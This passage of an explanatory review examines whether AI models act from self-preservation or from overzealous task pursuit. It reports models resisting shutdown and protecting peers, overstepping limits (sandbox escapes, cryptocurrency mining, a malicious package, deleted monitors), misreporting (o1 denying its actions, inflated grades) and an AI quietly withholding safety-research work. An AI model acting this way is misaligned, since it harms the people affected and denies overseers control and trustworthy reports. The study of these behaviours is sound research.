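When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini always followed the order. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials, and a difference between 33% and 50% could come from one run.

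Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, which they trace to the human writing in the training data. Evolution has shaped how people write about decisions, and a model that learns to predict their text also learns their habits. The table supports this kind of imitation better than it supports a stable goal of surviving. An agent that valued its life highly should take energy from others and refuse to walk into poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour half the time but always crossed the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when it was close to starving but usually refused to cross. Gemini might have had a weak interest in survival that the instruction to cross outweighed. That would not explain why Haiku disobeyed the instruction to protect itself but risked starving to help another agent.

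An agent could also refuse to cross the poison without any interest in survival. It may hesitate only because it expects to die before reaching the treasure, which would mean failing the task.

The prompt may also have encouraged the models to play a character. It contained references to dying and killing, and each agent had to describe its "thoughts and feelings" before choosing an action. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% of trials to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking entirely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior didn't change. They think GPT-4o's drop shows that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct and not strategic play. But a model that was continuing a story would also behave differently after being told it was in a game.

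### Models that protect other models

In 2026, a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would act to keep another model running (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*). Each tested model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not include protecting the other model. The tested model was only told about their past interactions, in a document or similar record.

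All eight models sometimes protected the other model by giving it better grades than it deserved, interfering with its shutdown or saving its weights from deletion. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved such a model's weights in up to 97%. The models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and asking for an appeals process.

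This behaviour defeats the assigned task, so it cannot be a means to it. Song's team also did not stress the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation for the earlier blackmail results does not apply. Self-interest doesn't explain the behaviour either, since the model that acts would lose nothing from the shutdown. This shows that a model can resist a shutdown without valuing its own survival. Some of what looked like self-preservation in other tests might therefore come from a broader reluctance to shut anything down.

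In the same experiments, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. This suggests that an interest in survival for its own sake doesn't explain the increase, since an agent with that interest would have it in both cases. Gemini 3 Flash gave the reason that the other model would "lose its partner" if Gemini was shut down.

Song told Kahn that her team did not know why models do this. Their candidate explanations include playing a role, repeating patterns from training data, applying the idea of harm too widely after safety training, and an actual motive to preserve peers. In Fortune (2026), the researchers mention "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and, more speculatively, a kind of solidarity among AIs. Putting a human in the peer's place can help distinguish these two. In later experiments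 with four models, a human employee facing dismissal received about as much protection as an AI facing shutdown. An aversion to harm would produce that result, as would imitation of people who cover for their colleagues, but solidarity among AIs would not.

Whatever the motive, these are the highest rates for recent models in any of the shutdown experiments, and they occurred without an emotional emergency or a threat to the model itself. They matter to companies that use one model to check another's work. Song's team also ran some scenarios in software that developers use to build real agents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently saved the other model's weights.

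### What models say they value

Researchers can also ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and made them choose one. They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

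From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome. Since models sometimes answer the same question differently, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which expresses how much the model wavers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If x is on average one unit better than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

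The formula fitted larger models better. As one check, Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences among three outcomes. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems of their own, and they report that some value their own existence more than human well-being.

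Consistent answers are evidence against the simplest version of imitation, in which a model makes up a new character for every question, because such a model would contradict itself more often. But answers can also be consistent because the texts the model learned from are consistent, or because training has given the model one steady character with opinions about everything. A forced choice also produces a ranking even if nothing depends on the choice. To show final self-interest, the model would have to give up some of its assigned objective to get what it says it prefers.

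Other results suggest that models' stated preferences are a poor guide to how they act when facing shutdown. In Hao and Ho's experiments, a model's answers about its own deletion changed greatly after short dialogues that only redefined what "I" referred to. Migliarini and colleagues avoided asking models whether they want to survive, because they expect safety training to teach models to say no. They counted how often models mentioned a conflict of interest or their own bias while giving advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 43% of its outputs and rarely favoured itself. DeepSeek R1 did so in 10%, more than most models, but favoured itself about half the time, so noticing a bias evidently doesn't always lead a model to correct for it.

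A model's later account of its behaviour can be even less reliable. Chin reports that when Apollo Research asked o1 about its actions in the tests, the model denied them or gave another explanation 99% of the time. Models can therefore claim to value survival without acting on it, or deny things they did to protect themselves.

### Contrived scenarios and models that recognise a test

Most of these scenarios are unlikely to occur in an ordinary office, and researchers often revised them until a model misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no misconduct in most of their first versions, so they rewrote them. They warn that revising scenarios this way can create false evidence of a motive. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario in which a model faces deletion until the model misbehaves in 20% of runs, and then removes the threat. The rate will probably fall regardless of how much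 the threat itself contributed, because the researcher chose details that happened to produce misconduct in combination with it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their revisions on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. They couldn't avoid the problem that a scenario designed to produce misconduct may be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

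A contrived scenario is also easier to recognise as a test, which can push the results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Chin reports that in Anthropic's study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. A model may also behave worse because it mistakes the obstacle for part of a puzzle. Google DeepMind found that in 33% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with the shutdown, the model considered whether the message belonged to the real challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but the model considered this in 89% of them. A model that resists for this reason has misunderstood what its user wants, which is a risk but not a sign that it values survival.

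Migliarini and colleagues tried to measure directly how awareness of being tested affects a model's self-preservation rate. When they changed the internal activity of a version of Llama 3.3 to suppress this awareness, the rate hardly moved, from 56.7% to 56.2%, so hidden awareness was probably not keeping this model's rate down. Changing the activity in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 39.9%. They could not do the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, so its low rate could reflect either fair judgment or recognition of the test.

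*Model Incrimination* (2026) studies these difficulties directly. A model may do harm because it is confused or because it has bad intent, so the researchers built six environments in which models do something worrying and practised finding out why. They begin by listing possible causes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had taken a similar approach with Gemini. They read its reasoning, guessed that the unfinished task was the cause, and tested this by moving the shutdown to after the task.

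## Whether more reasoning and training make models more self-interested

To test whether reasoning or training makes models more self-interested, researchers compare models that reason more with models that reason less, or change how a model is trained and measure the effect. Many of these comparisons use economic games in which helping others means giving up points, so researchers can count how many points a model gives up. Changing one detail of a shutdown scenario can show what triggers self-protection in a finished model, but not whether the model's reasoning or its training produced the tendency.

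### A game in which giving costs the giver

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a version of the public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a shared pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally among the four players, including any who contributed nothing. Each point contributed therefore returns two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor.

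| Number of other players who contribute | Points for a player who contributes | Points for a player who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player earns 50 points more by keeping their points, whatever the others do. But if all four keep their points, each ends with 100 instead of a possible 200. The selfish drivers on Pigou's two roads have the same problem.

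### Reasoning models and their counterparts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Li and Shirado had models from four developers play a single round of the game 100 times each, and compared the reasoning models with the others.

| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
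| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek rows compare separately released models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. The Claude row compares one model with a setting switched off and on, and it shows the smallest drop.

However, Li and Shirado also found that prompting a single model to reason more made it much less cooperative. When they had GPT-4o write out five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it cooperated in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by about 58%, although a model might treat such a request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

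Groups of four then played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures seem to measure how much more a group earned than it would have if every player had kept all their points. That gain can be at most 4,000, because four players can make 40 contributions over ten rounds and each adds a net 100 points to the group.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without making its own. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 players earned less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. Even the o1 players earned less than they could have in a cooperative group.

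### Free-riding when players can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game in which players could reward or punish one another. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pot for contributions. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members had 20 more tokens to spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the recipient.

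Each player earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Rate of free-riding | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
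| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The four models without special reasoning training never free-rode, while o1-mini free-rode in most rounds and earned slightly less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Llama contributed about as much as people did in an earlier experiment with the same design, where they averaged 18.3 tokens.

Among o3-mini players, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. Earnings still fell, probably in part because players punished more. They gave about one punishment for every five rewards at low effort, and almost one for every reward at high effort. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the recipient. The high-effort figures come from a single run of the game, so the trend is only suggestive, but it doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning makes a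 model keep more for itself.

### Results with later models

The models in these two experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are more mixed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

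When Affonso tested the same model with and without its thinking mode, cooperation rates differed little. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played against one another. This difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated.

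de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each do better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner who was either generous or exploitative. Of the older models, which didn't use extended reasoning, Claude 3.5 cooperated most, at 57%, and GPT-4o least, at 43%. The newer reasoning models all cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. They cooperated with generous partners in 91% of rounds and with exploitative ones in 18%.

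De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for both the player and the pair. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. The older models' explanations sometimes described matching their partner's behaviour, even though this lost them points. A failure to cooperate can therefore result from misunderstanding the game, and better reasoning can prevent that failure. The researchers caution that the two generations also differ in size and training. Even with reduced thinking, the newer models did better than the older ones.

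*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes another experiment, which varied only the amount of reasoning. Gemini played a prisoner's dilemma in which it was told how similar its partner was to itself. It cooperated more with similar partners, and the pattern was much the same at all four levels of reasoning effort. More effort mainly made the change from defecting to cooperating more abrupt as similarity increased.

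A model's cooperation rate can depend more on the setup of the game than on what the experiment was designed to compare. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma and 8% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, its rate was between those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The experiments used different payoffs, opponents and numbers of rounds, so a single cooperation rate is weak evidence of how selfish a model is.

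### Cooperation that lasts until the final round

A player can cooperate because it cares about its partner or because it wants the partner to keep cooperating. The last round can help distinguish these motives, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, although it may not have considered that the game was ending.

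Gemini's pattern fits an agent that cooperates only to earn points. But in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners who had a good reputation, while GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners. Gemini models thus seem to cooperate only to earn points in one game but not in another.

### When reasoning hurts the reasoner

Self-interested reasoning often recommends cooperation when a game goes on for long enough. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. After each round, there is a 99% chance of another, and the partner will defect forever once betrayed. Cooperating throughout is worth

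3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300

points on average. Defecting from the start is worth

5 + 0.99 × 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 104

A player who cares only about its own points should cooperate with such a partner.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four games against each other. After each round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The prompt told the agents to aim for long-term rewards. Giving them a longer record of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see the previous two rounds and 21% of the time when it could see 80. The decline was often smaller when the models did not write out their reasoning.

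These agents did not benefit from cooperating less. In one game, as Gemma 3 12B's memory grew, its cooperation fell from 51% to 10% and its own total reward fell from 8.6 to 5.2. Liu and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning referred less to future benefits and more to past events and risks. They suggest that one defection leads to another, and that the long record of retaliation then makes it hard for the players to trust each other again.

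### Whether the models were greedy

A model that keeps its points may value them, or it may have concluded that collecting points is its task. Li and Shirado's prompt gave the players no goal but described what each would "earn". In one trial, GPT-4o began its reasoning by clarifying the objective and ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", so it may have added an instruction that the prompt did not contain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave no goal, and o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

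The reasoning models' choices in other games don't fit a consistent desire for points. DeepSeek R1 never contributed in the public goods game, but when it could divide 100 points between itself and a stranger, it gave away 28 on average. In another game, it saw one player take points from another, and in all 100 trials it gave up six of its own points to penalise the offender. A player that cared only about its own score would have kept its points in the last two games. R1's behaviour looks more like a set of responses to different situations, perhaps learned from human descriptions of such games.

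In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how an explicit goal changes behaviour. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each and could contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund missed its target of 120 units, a disaster might destroy everyone's remaining units. In one condition, the probability of disaster was zero, so contributing helped nobody. The table shows the average total contribution per player in this condition.

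| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original wording said that the group "must" reach its target, and removing such language made little difference. But when the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing. Their earlier contributions had not been usefully generous, since nobody gained from them. The two models had apparently defaulted to contributing an equal share until the instruction overrode this.

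Huynh and colleagues did not tell any models that the group's payoff was what mattered, so they can't say whether stating any goal would have this effect or only a selfish one. They also used versions of Qwen and Grok without reasoning, so their result shows that an instruction can produce apparently selfish play, but not that reasoning models behave selfishly because they give themselves such an instruction. Models also differ in how strongly they respond to such instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's "selfish" and "collective" strategies differed less from each other than those of the Claude and GPT models tested.

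### Withholding help that costs nothing

If reasoning models played selfishly only because they lacked a group goal, telling them to serve the group should prevent it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten agents this instruction. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted finished work completed 204 tasks.

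Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, and teams of Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%, compared with 50% for the less capable o3-mini. Across the eight models tested, general ability was almost unrelated to performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone did not cause the failures.

To find the cause, the researchers automated parts of the exchange. When the software fulfilled all requests, o3 completed 95% as many tasks as the simple program, so it could do the work. When the software instead made all the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, it completed only 15% as many. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

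This goes against the instruction, but it isn't efficient self-interest either, because an agent was no better off withholding a piece than sharing it. In the ordinary runs, o3 also failed to submit more than half of the tasks for which it had everything it needed, although each submission would have earned it money. It seems to have treated the exchange as a negotiation even though there was nothing to negotiate over, which would fit imitation of human bargaining.

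The automated test may also exaggerate how unwilling some models are. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but when requests were sent automatically, its teams completed only 17% as many tasks as the simple program did. The large number of requests may have changed how it behaved.

### How feedback training can amplify a trait

These experiments don't show how training produces such habits. In one common method, training from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, developers fit a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen an unwanted trait. A comparison records which answer was better but not why. If answers with the trait also tend to be better written,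 the reward model may learn to favour the trait along with the writing.

Training of this kind usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. Suppose answers with the trait score Δr higher than otherwise similar answers. At the optimum, the odds of seeing the trait become

new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/β)

If 20% of answers have the trait before training, the odds are 1 to 4. With Δr = 0.6 and β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by about 400, so 99% of answers then have it. By the same rule, a trait that lowers the reward becomes rarer, so feedback training does not inherently favor self-interest.

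Hahm and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They first taught it to give good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that did not. In 41% of the comparisons used for training, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human judges showed a similar pattern. Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. When the researchers removed the difference in quality, selecting the highest-scoring answers no longer made the word more common.

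They also tried nine other traits, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, with a method called best-of-N sampling. The software generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a fraction b of the answers has the trait and those answers always score higher, the chosen answer has the trait with probability

1 − (1 − b)^N

With b = 10% and N = 16, this is 81%. All nine traits became more common as N grew.

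This result shows that human feedback could amplify self-preservation, but not that it normally does. The researchers deliberately linked the trait to better answers, and the experiment provides no evidence that ordinary models have this link. Best-of-N sampling also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this part of the study selected self-preserving text without training a model to produce more of it. The text may not reflect what the model would do if someone tried to shut it down.

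Even so, the mechanism is similar to what happens when training rewards a means as if it were an end. Hahm and colleagues found that existing remedies could not fully stop the amplification without making the answers worse.

### What happens when a community loses its concern for others

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how changing agents' values affected the group. They simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in three factories and could share resources, attack one another or look for better jobs. An agent that ran out of resources died. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove each of ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power, taken from a standard psychological theory.

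The population collapsed quickly when the agents lacked benevolence and became stable again when the prompt emphasised benevolence. Emphasising power kept the population low. The outcome shifted sharply once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, or once about three quarters had power emphasised.

These effects depend partly on scarcity built into the simulation. Together, the three factories could in theory produce up to 25 units a day, but in practice they produced less. Each of the 25 agents used about one unit a day, so unless they changed the factories' capacity by merging them, some would eventually starve or have to live on their savings. Concern for others might matter less in a richer community.

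The prompts supplied the values and no training took place, so the study is evidence about the effects of self-interest rather than its origin. It suggests that agents who care less about others can do worse even at surviving. But not every socially approved value helped, since removing tradition led to a brief population boom.

### Making models more cooperative

Models fail to cooperate for different reasons, so they need different remedies. Yadav and colleagues gave their agents a short procedure that told them to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks. This roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. o3 improved more when senders received a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared. Its output almost tripled, but it still completed only about half as many tasks as the simple program.

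The bonus gave a self-interested agent a reason to share, much as a well-designed private reward does. But o3's response doesn't prove that it was self-interested, since the bonus also made clear that the researchers wanted it to share. For Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared most of what others asked for, the bonus slightly reduced output.

Liu and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about a public goods game that emphasised long-term benefits. When the model had a record of 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not in the training data, reaching nearly 100% in two of them. The training did not noticeably harm the model's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

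The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, without looking at the final decision, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate in anything that looked like such a game, rather than to think further ahead. It also played only against copies of itself, so it would need testing against exploitative partners before anyone used it to negotiate.

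Developers who make one model cooperative can't assume that the next version will be. Affonso found that cooperation fell among OpenAI's smaller models, from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over that time, so greater capability alone can't explain why cooperation moved in opposite directions.

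## What has been seen in real use, and what developers now prescribe

Games and staged shutdowns put models in situations that researchers designed. Since late 2025, developers have also reported unwanted behaviour that they had not tried to provoke, in training runs, security tests and everyday work. If an act helped with the assigned task, the system may simply have pursued that task too hard. If it brought the system money, computing power or running time that the task didn't need, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation. Some of the reported acts neither helped with the task nor brought the system any of these resources.

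### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest case of an AI system diverting resources appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, a model trained for programming tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the developers' training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

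In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that can let an outside computer past the firewall. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors the team had set aside for training.

The mining and the tunnel didn't help with the assigned task. The team says that no prompt asked for either and that the tasks required neither. The behaviour looks like Omohundro's acquisition drive, since money and network access help with almost any goal. The team calls it one of the "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but readers can't tell from that label what goal, if any, the mining served. Coins that arrive after an episode ends would hardly help the agent pass that episode's programming tests.

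Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. ROME's training data included about a million code repositories and records of people working at the command line, and probably contained mining scripts. The agent may have reproduced a familiar use for a graphics processor. The violations came intermittently, with no clear pattern over time, so training doesn't seem to have steadily strengthened the behavior.

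Knowing who owned the wallet could help decide between these explanations. Mining software sends the coins it earns to a wallet address, and the team's account of the incident doesn't say where the agent got the address. If it came from a file the agent had copied, the coins would have gone to a stranger. If the agent had created the wallet, kept the key and returned to it in later episodes, that would be evidence of a lasting interest in resources.

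### A coding agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the incident in an essay, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

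The post could have served the task, because public pressure might have persuaded Shambaugh to accept the code. It did nothing obvious to keep the agent running. Its injured tone suggests imitated self-interest, since people often write angry posts about unfair maintainers. An anonymous person who claimed to run the agent later published the file that set its personality, which included an instruction to stand its ground when it was right. If that file is genuine, the agent's pride was partly a role its operator gave it. Outsiders can't check how much the operator intervened.

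### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Willison (2026) says their purpose was to get the test's solutions, so the gain was a higher score. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to cover their tracks. But hiding can help a system either finish its task or survive, so it doesn't identify the motive.

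The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to search its own records. In September 2026 it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model was supposed to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

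The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package whose name nobody had registered. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Registering there required an email address, and to get one the model tried to buy a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried out credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

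Mythos 5 was trying to get money for a phone number that the task seemed to require. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This explanation replaced one from July, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

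Later experiments cast doubt on what the models had written. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real after only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the record and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. With stronger evidence that the system was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only after an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

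A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The model's chances of survival were the same in both conditions, so its tendency to keep going looks more like momentum than a wish to survive.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but one of its decisions probably made matters worse. It had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a rule, and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees found the final version more usable, but Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake.

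OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less lazy about difficult tasks but sometimes went ahead without permission. At both companies, models that became more efficient in the everyday sense also became more likely to cross limits.

### Smaller violations in evaluations and everyday work

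A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, all with minimal effects. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, one model found a flaw in the server and used it to run the calculations itself. Mythos 5 obtained data that a state agency charges for by using an access token that the agency's public website gives every visitor. Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, and the actions again served the assigned task.

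In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 did something that benefited nobody. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. The tip was supposedly from someone who remembered seeing a person matching a description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change that view.

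Ekonomist's *OpenAI testlerinde şok davranış* reports that in October OpenAI also described agents that had silenced or deleted the software monitoring them. OpenAI said the agents were trying to finish their tasks quickly, not acting out of malice.

### Work that a model quietly withheld

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a case that too much persistence can't explain. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when they used it for safety research. They tested this with pairs of programming tasks that had the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked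 like research on improving AI capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI looked for the cause of the gap. The gap shrank from 6 to 5 percentage points when OpenAI left out runs in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when it left out runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. When OpenAI also left out every run that contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points.

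OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is too much caution. Safety research often involves activities that look harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring, and an instruction to be careful increased the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the automated graders gave somewhat higher scores to quiet withholding than to refusing or doing the whole job, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

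The assigned task suffered, and Astra didn't obviously gain anything. A self-interested system might still act this way, because safety research produces the tools that developers use to detect and correct such systems. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra had a strategy to obstruct the research or influence decisions about its own deployment, but couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

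Researchers could also compare Astra's performance on work that looks harmless but would make it easier to shut down with its performance on work that looks harmful but would not affect its future. Self-interest should reduce its performance on the first kind of work, and excessive caution should reduce it on the second.

### How to tell persistence from self-interest

Most of the break-ins and smaller violations are consistent with a system pursuing its task too far. ROME's mining, the police tip and Astra's withheld work don't fit that explanation well, but none of them shows that the system valued its own survival or gain. Self-interest and excessive pursuit of a task should leave different evidence in a full record of an agent's actions.

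| What the record covers | Excessive pursuit of the task | Final self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to quit when the task has become impossible | May take it | Avoids it if quitting would end the run |
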